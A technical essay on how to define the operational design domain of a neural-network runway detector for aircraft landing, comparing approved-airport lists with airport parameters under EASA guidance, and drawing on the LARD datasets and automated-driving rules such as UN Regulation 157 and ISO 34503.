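# Defining where a runway perception system may be used: airport parameters or a list of approved airports

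## Runway perception and what EASA asks of its operating domain

Runway perception is the task of finding a runway in images from an aircraft's camera so that an onboard computer can work out the aircraft's position relative to where it should land. Recent systems use neural networks, which are programs that learn from many labeled example images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, expects the developer of such a network to state the conditions in which the network should work. Engineers call this statement the operational design domain (ODD).

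Suppose a company trains and tests a runway detector on images from forty airports and obtains approval for it. An operator then wants to use it at another airport, from which the company has no images. Whether this airport is inside the ODD depends on how the company defined the ODD. If the ODD lists the forty airports, the new one is outside until someone adds it. The company could instead have specified permitted values for airport parameters, which are fixed properties of the airport and its procedures, such as the marking scheme, the surface and the approach slope. Any airport with those values would then be inside, even if nobody at the company had ever looked at it. This is far more useful to the operator, but it needs far more argument, because someone has to show that the listed properties are the ones that the detector's errors depend on.

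### From a camera image to a position

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) includes a worked example of a runway perception system, Daedalean's Visual Landing System. The system is for general aviation aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day, in weather good enough for visual flight. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and ordinary software crops the image to it. A network then locates the runway's corners in the cropped image. Ordinary software uses the corners to compute the aircraft's position, smooths the result over successive images, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the glide path, sideways and vertically, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would.

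The last stage uses geometry to calculate the camera's position from the runway corners in the image, the runway's real dimensions and the camera's optics. A runway looks half as wide from twice the distance, so its apparent width shows how far away it is. Errors in the corners therefore cause errors in the calculated position. If the network places the corners so that the runway looks a tenth too wide, a distance estimate from width alone will be about 270 m too short for an aircraft 3 km away.

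Only the first two stages involve learning, and they are where a new airport can cause trouble. To prepare the training data, people mark the four runway corners in every image. A training algorithm compares the network's output with those marks and adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the difference. Nobody writes down what a runway looks like. An engineer programming a detector by hand might specify two long converging edges with a row of white bars at the near end, and a reviewer could check that rule against any airport's chart. With a trained network, the reviewer has weights and test results instead. The network may respond to the white bars, the contrast between asphalt and grass, or something beside the runway. In the Daedalean example, the developers investigated this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. EASA lists reliance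 on non-generic markings or adjacent objects among the faults that such maps can reveal.

### The standing of the guidance

The concept paper consists mainly of numbered objectives, which state what "the applicant should" do, and "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting an objective that EASA expects to accept. Several of the strongest statements about coverage appear only as means of compliance. Neither kind is law, and EASA describes the text as a first set of usable objectives and expressly not as definitive guidance. It can still be applied to a real project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a point on that project. Aviation grades software and hardware items by the harm a fault in them could do. For supervised learning (learning from labeled examples, as here), EASA will initially accept only applications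 whose learned constituents contain no item at the two most demanding grades, A and B.

EASA is preparing formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the basis for the work. The task starts with generic means of compliance and a general framework that responds to the EU AI Act, then adapts the rules for individual fields of aviation, from initial airworthiness to aerodromes. EASA published its first notice of proposed amendment (NPA) for the task, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026. An NPA is a non-binding draft for public comment, and its wording can change before adoption. Until final rules replace Issue 02, an applicant bases its case on that document and on whatever EASA has agreed for the individual project.

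Much of the technical detail should come from industry. A joint group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart in this work, is writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In March 2024 EASA still listed that work as in progress. The standard bears on the airport question because EASA anticipates that the definition of ODD parameters "should be the outcome of relevant industry standards". Once published, it will count toward an approval only if the regulator accepts it as a means of compliance.

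### Operational domain and operational design domain

EASA distinguishes between the operational domain (OD) and the operational design domain (ODD). The OD covers the conditions in which the whole AI-based system should function, including geography and weather. The ODD applies to the "AI/ML constituent", the part containing the trained model and the ordinary software immediately around it. The applicant refines the OD to produce the ODD. For a runway detector, the OD might specify daytime and visual conditions, and the ODD would add image brightness, contrast and camera blur caused by vibration. A range in the ODD can be narrower than the corresponding range in the OD or, in exceptional cases, wider, when training on extra values improves performance within the range the aircraft will actually meet.

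EASA defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a constituent "is specifically designed to function as intended", and gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. It adapted this definition from the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, but left out the final item, "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". The aviation equivalent would have been runway characteristics, which are airport parameters. The words "including but not limited to" still allow an applicant to define the ODD by such parameters, but the definition doesn't mention them. It does mention geographical restrictions, of which a list of airports is the plainest example.

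EASA also added a distribution, which SAE's definition lacks. In EASA's version, the ODD consists of operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" within which the constituent should operate, and one parameter's range may depend on the value of another. Under SAE's definition, a road either has the required characteristics or lacks them. Under EASA's, an applicant that permits both asphalt and concrete runways also has to state how often each will occur. On this reading, a detector designed for nine asphalt landings in ten is outside its ODD with an operator who flies mostly to concrete runways, even if every landing has permitted values. EASA does not specify whether the applicant should count images, landings or airports when stating the distribution.

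### Parameters and data

The objectives that follow from this are part of what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Learning assurance extends the older practice of development assurance, in which engineers trace each piece of a design back to a requirement.

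Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD parameters and traces them, where applicable, to the OD parameters. EASA does not prescribe a list of parameters. Under Objective DA-07, the applicant validates the result. The anticipated means is a review in which experts in system integration and constituent development check that the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. EASA's examples of elements that can be defined only in words are weather conditions, period of the year and airspace structure. Runway markings and airport surroundings would fit well among these, but EASA does not mention them.

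If the experts miss a parameter, the system may receive what EASA calls a "novelty", an input that lies within the ODD as described but would have fallen outside it if the applicant had described the domain correctly, with at least one more parameter. EASA attributes novelties in general to a lack of characterization of the ODD. A clear example is an unseen airport where every listed parameter is in range but the detector handles the images badly for a reason nobody listed. The applicant should detect and manage novelties during development, but if the data contain no images of an airport, a novelty there can only be discovered when somebody flies there.

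Under Objective DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements for the training, validation and test sets, including completeness and representativeness. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, with "sufficiently" defined by the applicant's own data quality requirements. It is representative if the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to the one the system will meet in use. These two requirements can conflict. If one approach in a thousand goes to a steep, narrow runway with worn markings, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten of that kind, which is probably too few to learn from or test on. Adding more of these images makes the set more complete but less representative.

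Under Objective DM-07, the applicant must verify the data against these requirements. To check completeness, EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into multidimensional boxes, and counting the data points in each box. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests on simple quantities such as altitude or time of day. It concedes that such quantities may be too shallow for images: "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". This is a serious limitation for airports because much of the visual difference between approaches comes from the background, which no finite list of parameters can fully describe.

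As a partial remedy, EASA describes a discriminator, a function that takes a set of images and returns the probability that they come from the intended distribution. The images don't need labels, so an operator could in principle photograph a few approaches to the new airport and test those images, which would be much cheaper than collecting and labeling a training set. But the test would still require images from the new airport, which defining the domain by parameters was supposed to make unnecessary.

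Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), tested many such methods in a two-year project for EASA. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and found that no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them. All the methods gave fuzzy information and needed rigorous expert analysis. Their cases were speech transcription for air traffic control, damage detection on aircraft surfaces and a collision avoidance system for drones, so the project did not measure runway images directly. Damage detection is the most similar case, and it gives little reason to expect runways to be easier.

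Objective DM-08 requires the applicant to verify the data to confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate. It does not itself require every kind of airport in the ODD to appear in the test data. The anticipated means of compliance does call for test data that cover the whole ODD, but "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and EASA does not define how much is necessary. Similarly, Objective LM-16 says that the applicant should confirm that verification of the trained model is complete, and only the means of compliance adds that the evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Surface and marking scheme, for example, would have to be tested together only if the applicant had defined both as parameters.

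### Performance on new data

Covering the ODD with data is a means to an end, which is that the network performs well on images it has never processed. Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalization bounds, and in Objective LM-14 the applicant verifies them with the test data. The generalization gap G is the difference between the error in development, E_in, and the expected error in operation, E_out. A bound is a statement of the form

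P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the tolerated probability of being wrong. The classical bound depends on the number of training examples n and on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is:

G < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

For an illustrative family with d of one million, n of one million and δ of 0.05, this gives a gap of up to 0.83, which barely constrains an error rate between 0 and 1. With a hundred million images, the gap is still up to 0.23. EASA acknowledges the problem and points to bounds that depend on a large test set, not on the model's complexity.

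For an unseen airport, the assumption about how the data were drawn is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The probability in the bound is taken over datasets drawn from the input space, and EASA defines generalization as good performance on unseen data "from the same distribution as the training data set". The bound assumes this condition and cannot show that it holds. New images of a familiar runway plausibly meet it. Images of a forty-first airport meet it only if the first forty were roughly a random sample of the airports where the system will operate, and a company that collects data near its own base does not have such a sample.

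The stability objectives do not establish that a model will work at a new airport either. Objective LM-12 itself requires the applicant to verify the stability of the trained model "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". But stability means that a small change in the input, such as sensor noise, causes only a small change in the output, and moving from one airport to another alters nearly every pixel. Objective LM-11, which concerns the learning algorithm, comes closer to the problem. It requires the applicant to analyze how much the trained model changes when the training data fluctuate, and EASA's examples are replaced data points, added noise and labeling errors. An applicant could remove all the images of one airport, retrain the model, and test it on that airport. This would be quite informative, but the objective does not require it.

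### Where airports appear in the text

None of these objectives mentions airports or runways. The Daedalean example does, but its main operating parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast for the camera. Glide slope comes closest to an airport parameter, since a published approach has a nominal angle, but the example lists it with quantities that vary from one image to the next. Elsewhere, the example restricts the airports by specifying that the runways have a hard surface and that the aircraft flies over "a given region of the world", but it doesn't turn either restriction into a parameter with a range and a distribution.

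The example is more specific about how the developers divided the data. They made sure that the validation and test sets included some runways the network had not trained on, and they compared its performance on seen and unseen runways. This is good practice and goes beyond the general objective, which for safety-related applications essentially requires only that the test set share no data point with the other two sets. That objective would still allow one frame in the training set and another in the test set to come from the same landing, a second apart.

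EASA addresses the move to another airport in one place, where it discusses reusing earlier models. It notes that a function approved for a specified airport "may need to be approved for another airport" and classes this as a change of installation. Under its table of the work involved, the applicant revisits the boundaries of the ODD, although EASA expects no new parameter. Data collection, labeling and verification apply again, as do the objectives on generalization, stability and robustness. The data quality requirements carry over from the earlier project. EASA expects no new validation of requirements, so experts would not review again whether the parameters are the right ones.

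All of this work assumes that the approval named specific airports, so adding another changes the domain. If the applicant defined the ODD by airport properties and the forty-first airport has all of them, the domain has not changed, and EASA's wording does not trigger the work.

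## Two ways to state which airports are covered

An ODD boundary can be an airport list, which names every airport or runway where operators may use the system. Alternatively, a parameterized ODD sets the boundary by giving permitted values for measurable properties.

The exact definitions are easier to give for runway ends than for airports, because aircraft can land from either end of a runway and the two ends can differ in markings, lighting and approach slope. An airport list is a set of n named runway ends:

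L = {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}

A runway end is inside if it is one of the n. A parameterized ODD is a membership test:

P = {r : p₁(r) ∈ V₁, …, pₖ(r) ∈ Vₖ}

Here pᵢ(r) is the value of property i at runway end r, and Vᵢ is the set of permitted values for that property. If the permitted values of one property depend on another, a single set of permitted combinations replaces the separate sets. This definition does not require listing the members of P or knowing how many there are.

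EASA's definition of the ODD allows both forms, and its landing example uses a restriction that lies between them, "a given region of the world". A region is a membership test, like a list, but it includes airports that nobody has photographed. Because a camera can't detect an airport's coordinates, the restriction helps only if the airports in the region look alike. An applicant who specifies a region is therefore relying on visual properties without stating them.

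An applicant who lists forty runway ends makes a separate claim about each and can support it with images taken there. If the applicant instead submits the permitted parameter values P, the claim covers every runway end with those values, including any not yet built. Images from some runway ends then have to support the claim about others.

### Checking membership when airports change

A flight dispatcher can check a list of approved airports by reading it. Checking an airport against a set of required properties takes more work, because someone has to find the value of each one. The approach slope is on published charts, but other properties need judgment. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes Daedalean's Visual Landing System and its flight tests for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).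 The paper requires a "fairly maintained" runway, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a given runway qualifies.

Software can also check membership during the flight. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor can test an image against the ODD using metadata, such as the aircraft's position, or the image itself, and warns that the boundaries defined in these two ways do not always align. An airport's record may correctly state that the runway has threshold stripes on a day when snow covers them. Only the record is available before departure, and the aircraft is already on approach by the time the camera shows the snow. The image is little help in checking an airport list, because a painted runway number doesn't identify the airport.

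If a listed airport repaints its runway with a different threshold pattern, the runway stays on the list because its name hasn't changed, even though its approval was based on images of the old paint. A list therefore also needs a rule that someone monitor each airport and suspend it after a relevant change. Under a parameter definition, the repainted runway remains covered only if the new pattern is permitted. The regulator doesn't have to amend anything, but the operator still has to find out about the new paint.

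A newly opened airport is inside P from its first day if all its values are permitted, whereas a list has to be amended.

### Airport, pose and weather parameters

Most of the numbers in published runway ODDs describe the aircraft's pose, its position and orientation relative to the runway. Pose changes from one image to the next and weather changes by the hour, while airport parameters usually stay the same for years. Ten thousand images of approaches to one runway end can therefore each show a different pose while all showing the same marking scheme.

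Weather partly depends on the airport, though. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, note that the distribution of image brightness or contrast can depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal, for example, have different weather. Because EASA's definition includes distributions, an applicant who allows any airport with the right markings and surface also has to decide which airports' weather to assume.

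The vertical angle causes the most confusion. An airport's approach slope is the angle of its published descent path, and is an airport parameter. Published ODDs mostly limit the aircraft's actual angle above the horizontal, measured from a point on the runway, which is part of the aircraft's pose. Balduzzi and colleagues call this the effective glide slope angle and allow 2.5° to 8°, measured from a point 150 feet (46 m) past the threshold, the near end of the runway. Other developers measure it from about 300 m past the threshold, where large markings show pilots where to aim.

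The two conventions give different angles for the same flight. On a 3° path that meets the runway 305 m past the threshold, the effective angle is 3.2° at a distance of 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) and 4.3° at 0.3 nautical miles, where the system's guidance ends. On a 5.5° path, it rises from 5.9° to 7.8°. If the aircraft has to stay within the 8° limit for the whole approach, the published slope can be at most about 5.6° with that touchdown point.

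### Published domains compared

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset of mostly generated images from a French group that includes Airbus and the aerospace laboratory ONERA. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) describes LARD v1, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes LARD v2. Both papers specify an approach cone, which is a set of permitted aircraft positions and orientations, and a few conditions on the runway. For example, the runway must have threshold stripes, the row of white bars across its near end that the group calls a "piano".

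| Limit | Balduzzi and colleagues | LARD v1 | LARD v2 | EASA's landing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | Centerline and runway number clearly visible | Threshold stripes | Threshold stripes | Not stated |
| Surface | Hard, fairly maintained | Not stated | Not stated | Hard |
| Vertical angle | 2.5° to 8°, from 46 m past the threshold | 2.2° to 3.8°, from 300 m past | 1.8° to 5.2°, from 305 m past | Glide slope named, no range |
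| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 280 to 6,000 m | Named, no range |
| Several runways | Allowed; pilot or another system selects | Aircraft may be in the cone of only one | Allowed | Allowed; operator selects |
| Light and weather | Sun above 5°, visibility at least 4 km | Clear daylight | Optimal weather | Daytime visual conditions |
| Which airports | Runway active and in the onboard database | No further limit | Aimed at major commercial airports | A given region of the world |

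None of these is an airport list, although LARD's developers had to choose airports by name to make their images. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite imagery. The detector's ODD is still defined by the cone and the conditions, and the airport names only describe the data. Ducoffe and colleagues include a test task on runways absent from training.

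Balduzzi and colleagues include runways with a centerline and a number but no threshold stripes in their domain, while both versions of LARD exclude them. Bougacha and colleagues kept the stripes condition even though they used only major airports, because some of those airports also have smaller runways with other markings. An airport can therefore have some runways inside the domain and others outside it, and a list of airport names would not distinguish between them.

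LARD v1 excluded far more by covering only airports with one runway. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, so this one parameter, chosen to simplify the detector's task, put most of the intended market outside the domain.

Stated properties can also leave it unclear whether a runway is covered. Balduzzi and colleagues expect their system to work on "precision and non-precision runways", two FAA categories that differ in markings. Their flight tests included runway 12L at Vero Beach, Florida, which they class as a visual runway. If it had the required centerline and number, it met the domain's marking requirement but not its category requirement. The network, which had not trained on any runway at that airport, did well on two of the four approaches to 12L. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the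 system gave no guidance. A list of approved airports would make clear whether 12L was covered, but with stated properties, whether the applicant should count those two approaches as failures inside the domain depends on which requirement is used.

On the same day, the testers flew a steep 8° approach at Orlando Melbourne International Airport, and Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well. The angle is at the upper limit of their domain and well outside that of LARD v1. It is also outside the nominal domain of LARD v2, which also has an "Extended ODD" for values past a limit but within twice that limit. If the doubling applies to the 5.2° figure, the approach falls within the Extended ODD. EASA's example gives no range, so readers can't tell from it whether the approach would be covered.

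The testers chose 8° to try the edge of the range, so the angle is a property of that flight rather than of Orlando Melbourne. Airports with steep published slopes often have them because of hills or tall buildings, so a detector there would face a steep view and an unusual background together. The Orlando approach supports the claim about the angle but provides very little evidence about the background. A published slope of 5.5° that meets the runway 305 m past the threshold would be just inside the domain defined by Balduzzi and colleagues and outside both nominal LARD domains.

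**The runway database.** The requirement that a runway be "present in onboard database" has a similar effect to an airport list, since the system gives no guidance to a runway without an entry. But an entry contains only the runway's name, the coordinates of its two ends, its width and its slope (the runway's own gradient). The software needs the width to calculate the aircraft's position and the slope to correct its altitude. Balduzzi and colleagues do not require a test at the runway before adding an entry. They even expect that later versions could do without the database by estimating width and slope from onboard sensors. If the database granted permission, removing it would remove the limit on which airports are covered, and they don't treat its removal that way.

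The two functions can fail separately, so the permission may be sound while the geometry is wrong. If an airport repaints a 45 m wide runway to 30 m and the database still contains 45 m, an aircraft 2 km away that uses the width to calculate its distance will get 3 km, even if the network places the corners perfectly. Bougacha and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they built LARD v2. The runway corners in the open database they started from were typically a few meters off, and further off where an airport had renewed its markings, so they had to correct every runway's coordinates.

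### From limits on the approach to properties of the image

All these limits describe airports, aircraft and weather, but the network receives only pixels, so the limits must be translated into conditions on the image. Cappi and colleagues do this for LARD v1. They start with the whole system, which should permit a landing whenever the aircraft is in the approach cone. For the detection stage, they simplify the task by also requiring that the runway has threshold stripes, that the aircraft is in the cone of only one runway, and that the runway is fully visible. Each restriction has to be negotiated with the system's designers because it reduces what the aircraft can do.

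Their first image-level ODD contained every image a camera might record on approach to any of a vast number of runways. They called this unexploitable because nobody could check a dataset against it. To make it usable, they projected the geometry into the image, asked experts which visible features matter, and wrote data quality requirements. They also limited the domain to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added a flight simulator that removed the need for this limit.

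The geometric part is exact. One matrix converts a point on the runway into coordinates relative to the camera, and a second projects it onto the image. For a point X meters to the right of the camera's axis, Y meters below it and Z meters ahead, the position in the image is

u = f·X/Z, v = f·Y/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. LARD v2's images are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60°, which makes f about 887. At 3 km, a runway 45 m wide is 13 pixels across. If it is 2,500 m long and the camera is level, it is about 23 pixels tall from a 3° path and 43 from a 5.5° path. Approach slope thus has a definite counterpart in the image, and a developer can count whether the dataset contains enough runways of each shape.

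No such formula exists for markings, surface or surroundings, so Cappi and colleagues have experts sort visible features by the part they should play:

- **Primary concepts** are essential to recognizing a runway: its four-sided shape, a clear edge against the land around it, and the main markings.
- **Secondary concepts** can support a detection but may be absent, such as a control tower or a parallel taxiway.
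- **Tertiary concepts** should have no effect at all. These include the color of the surrounding land, buildings, mountains and water.
- **Quaternary concepts** count against a detection, such as the cars and central divider of a highway.

This sorting determines which airport properties need limits. If surroundings have no effect on the detector, the applicant can leave them out of the ODD and admit airports in any landscape. But the category describes how the detector should behave, and a trained network may behave differently. Until tests show that the landscape doesn't affect detection, the cautious choice is to make surroundings a parameter and support each kind of landscape with data.

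Cappi and colleagues add that the useful features change with distance. For example, a threshold stripe 1.8 m wide covers about half a pixel in a LARD v2 image taken from 3 km, so for much of the approach the detector cannot resolve the individual stripes that the ODD requires. Requiring stripes still excludes some airports, which may be useful if runways with stripes are also alike in other ways. In that case, the stripes are a proxy for those other properties, much as EASA's region is.

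### An example domain

A small invented domain with five airport parameters makes later calculations easier to follow. Its categories do not come from any regulation or real system.

| Parameter | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | 4 | Centerline and number only; with threshold stripes; with stripes and aiming-point markings; a national variant |
| Lighting | 3 | None; edge lights; edge and approach lights |
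| Surface | 3 | Asphalt; concrete; asphalt with concrete ends |
| Surroundings | 8 | Farmland; grassland; forest; desert; town; industrial land; coast; mountains |
| Approach slope | 3 | 2.5° to 3.5°; above 3.5° to 4.5°; above 4.5° to 5.5° |

Each combination of values is called a cell, and there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 8 × 3 = 864 cells. For example, all concrete runway ends with threshold stripes, edge lights, forest around them and a 3° slope belong to the same cell. A runway end in a coastal town would fit two kinds of surroundings, so the applicant also needs a rule for choosing between them.

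A list of forty runway ends falls in at most forty of the 864 cells, less than 5%. An applicant who adopts the whole example domain claims that the detector works in all of them. Some cells may contain no real runway and others may contain hundreds, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### The practical case for each boundary

The best reason to use an airport list is that the applicant doesn't need to know which properties matter. If the detector relies on a pale roof beside the threshold, approaches flown at that airport include the roof, even if nobody thought to make roofs a parameter. The list is also easy to enforce, because the regulator can remove one runway after an incident without reconsidering the others. An airline that flies to forty airports gets nearly everything it needs from a list.

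Private pilots don't fly to a fixed set of airports, so a list can fail them when the system would be most useful. If weather closes the destination, the nearest suitable runway may be one that the developer never visited. The system would then give no guidance there, even if the runway were ordinary. The developer could add airports in advance, but EASA expects more work for each one. With a parameterized ODD, the applicant has to make a harder argument, but only once, and the pilot can use the system at any runway that meets the parameters.

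An applicant can also combine the two, requiring a runway to be on the list and its current properties to be within the permitted values. A runway repainted with markings outside those values would then be excluded even before anyone edits the list. This suits an airline with stable routes, but it doesn't help a private pilot diverted to a runway that isn't on the list.

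## Mapped areas and road attributes in automated driving

Automated car companies had to choose between listing places and specifying their properties before aviation did. A robotaxi company usually draws a service area on a map and surveys every street in it. A carmaker whose customers drive anywhere must define the boundary by road attributes, such as the type of road and how it separates opposing traffic. Regulators have accepted both approaches, so an applicant with a parameterized runway ODD could cite those approvals as a precedent, though how much that helps depends on what else the approvals relied on.

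### A shared vocabulary for road conditions

BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known as PAS 1883, is a British specification of the conditions a developer should consider. It informed an international standard, ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025 and now gives guidance on applying ISO 34503 in *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025). ISO 34503 is mainly for Level 3 systems, which may prompt a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can reach a safe state without one.

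Both standards sort conditions into three branches. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalents for a runway detector.

| Branch | Examples for roads | Nearest runway equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery (things that stay in place) | Road type, lane markings, surface, road edge, junctions, buildings, zones | Markings, lighting, surface, surroundings |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, fog, height of the sun, connectivity | Weather, visibility, daylight |
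| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, the vehicle's own speed | Other aircraft, the aircraft's own pose |

Most airport parameters would count as scenery. Approach slope fits that category less well and most closely resembles the pre-defined route, which BSI allows as an attribute of the vehicle. Cappi and colleagues have already applied part of the scheme to aviation, following ISO 34503 in separating fixed from moving elements in runway images.

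BSI lists zones under scenery, and these include geofenced areas (areas with a boundary drawn on a map) and whole regions or states. A named place is therefore one of the attributes, so a developer can write an ODD that requires both a certain city and a certain kind of road.

BSI requires a developer who names a broad category to comply with everything in it, including unlisted types. "Roundabouts", for example, covers five types, from mini to double, each with or without traffic signals. The same rule would be demanding for airports, because an applicant who wrote "asphalt" for a runway would have to include fresh black asphalt, faded gray asphalt and asphalt covered in repair patches.

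One of BSI's worked examples is a trial of automated vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The ODD permits shared space, cracks in the surface, wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm an hour, and it excludes potholes. It doesn't name the park, so read literally it covers any shared space with those properties, although the trial took place in only one. BSI offers the example only to illustrate the notation, but it shows how easily an ODD written for one site can cover others.

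In its standard, ISO distinguishes a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) from its target operational domain, the conditions where it will work. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. The remedy is for the vehicle to be able to perform a fallback maneuver when it leaves its ODD.

### Motorway attributes in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a vehicle's steering and speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. It entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. UNECE, the UN commission that oversees vehicle regulations, permits these systems on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and are designed to physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation does not name roads, so a new motorway qualifies if it has those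 properties.

GlobalAutoRegs' regulatory database entry *UN R157* (2021) shows that the original regulation applied to highway speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, a later version has permitted speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, which made more of the road's properties matter. Under a further amendment, cars may make regular lane changes only on roads "where it is possible to assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle" (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2025). For heavy buses and trucks, the lane they move into must have a speed limit for all vehicles.

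The roads on which an automated driving system may be used depend on its sensors as well as on the roads themselves. Suppose a car traveling at 100 km/h wants to change lanes and its rear sensors reach 150 m. A vehicle approaching from behind at 130 km/h needs 18 seconds to close that gap, but one approaching at 250 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network, needs 3.6 seconds. A manufacturer with better sensors could therefore justify including more roads. The same would apply to runway detectors, since one detector may work on runways with worn markings where another fails.

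The two original road conditions directly make driving safer. For example, a barrier keeps oncoming cars out of the lane whether or not the automated car would have recognized them. Threshold stripes don't remove anything from a runway image, so an applicant who requires them is predicting that the detector will do well on images that contain them. Only tests of the detector can support that prediction.

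### How Waymo enlarges its service area

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers without a human driver inside areas it has mapped. Its staff first drive the streets manually to record lanes, curbs, crosswalks and traffic signals in a detailed three-dimensional map. The cars then drive themselves, initially with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one, carrying employees and later the public. Waymo also maps and tests new streets before adding them to a service area.

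A road inside the mapped area may still be outside the ODD. Waymo's public safety report also includes road types, speed, weather and time of day in its ODD. Public passengers could not ride on freeways until November 2025, even where freeways ran through a service area. Waymo expanded the permitted road types separately from the mapped area, after years of driving on surface streets in the same cities.

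Before it enters a city, Waymo mostly publishes its methods, including how it decides that a system is ready and how it structures its safety case. Its strongest results are comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers in cities where it already operates. Its researchers published one such comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. A new city has no such record when service begins, so Waymo has to assume that its performance in earlier cities carries over, as a runway developer does with a new airport. But Waymo tests that assumption on the new city's streets before it carries passengers there.

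### Drive Pilot: road attributes and a map together

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, combined the two kinds of boundary. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, which allowed drivers to look away from the road in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 the authority approved a version for up to 95 km/h. The car compared what its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detected with a high-definition map. At launch, Mercedes said 13,191 km of German motorway was suitable for the system.

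A motorway could thus meet every condition in Regulation 157 and still be unavailable because the map did not cover it. The map resembles the onboard database that Balduzzi and colleagues require for runways, but it also gives the car an independent description of the lanes ahead to compare with the camera images. The runway database only supports the position calculation and cannot be used to detect whether the surroundings look unusual.

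The United States does not apply Regulation 157, so Mercedes needed separate permission from individual states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit in 2023 that named highways in five parts of the state and a route toward Nevada. The permit also limited the system to daylight and 40 mph (64 km/h) and excluded construction zones, heavy rain and city streets. The same system was therefore limited by road attributes under European regulation and by both attributes and named areas in California.

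### The UN regulation adopted in 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report carried by CTV News, explains that the forum voted in June on identical rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

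The version for the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave formal notice that it had received draft Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and opened a six-month period for objections. A UNECE official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

Sidley, a law firm that analyzed the draft global rules, found that manufacturers must describe both the ODD's geographic limits and its attributes, namely road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users. But according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working group that drafted the rules left a taxonomy for describing ODDs out of the first version. Regulators have not agreed to make manufacturers use a common vocabulary, although ISO 34503 provides one.

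The rules also depend less on the boundary than one might expect. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session records quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A manufacturer that chooses an attribute badly can therefore learn of the mistake from incidents on the road and correct the ODD. This works best when operating experience accumulates quickly and individual failures are survivable.

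Mutual recognition raises the same difficulty as an unseen airport, because an authority in one country approves a system for roads in another. In July 2026, two industry associations proposed an amendment to Regulation 157 to address this, and a UN working party approved it with changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the proposal requires manufacturers active in several territories to provide information on local traffic rules and on testing specific to each territory. It also requires the approving authority to consult the receiving authorities at least 30 days beforehand. Carmakers evidently did not expect general motorway attributes to answer every question about a new country.

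### Scenarios for cars, data for aircraft

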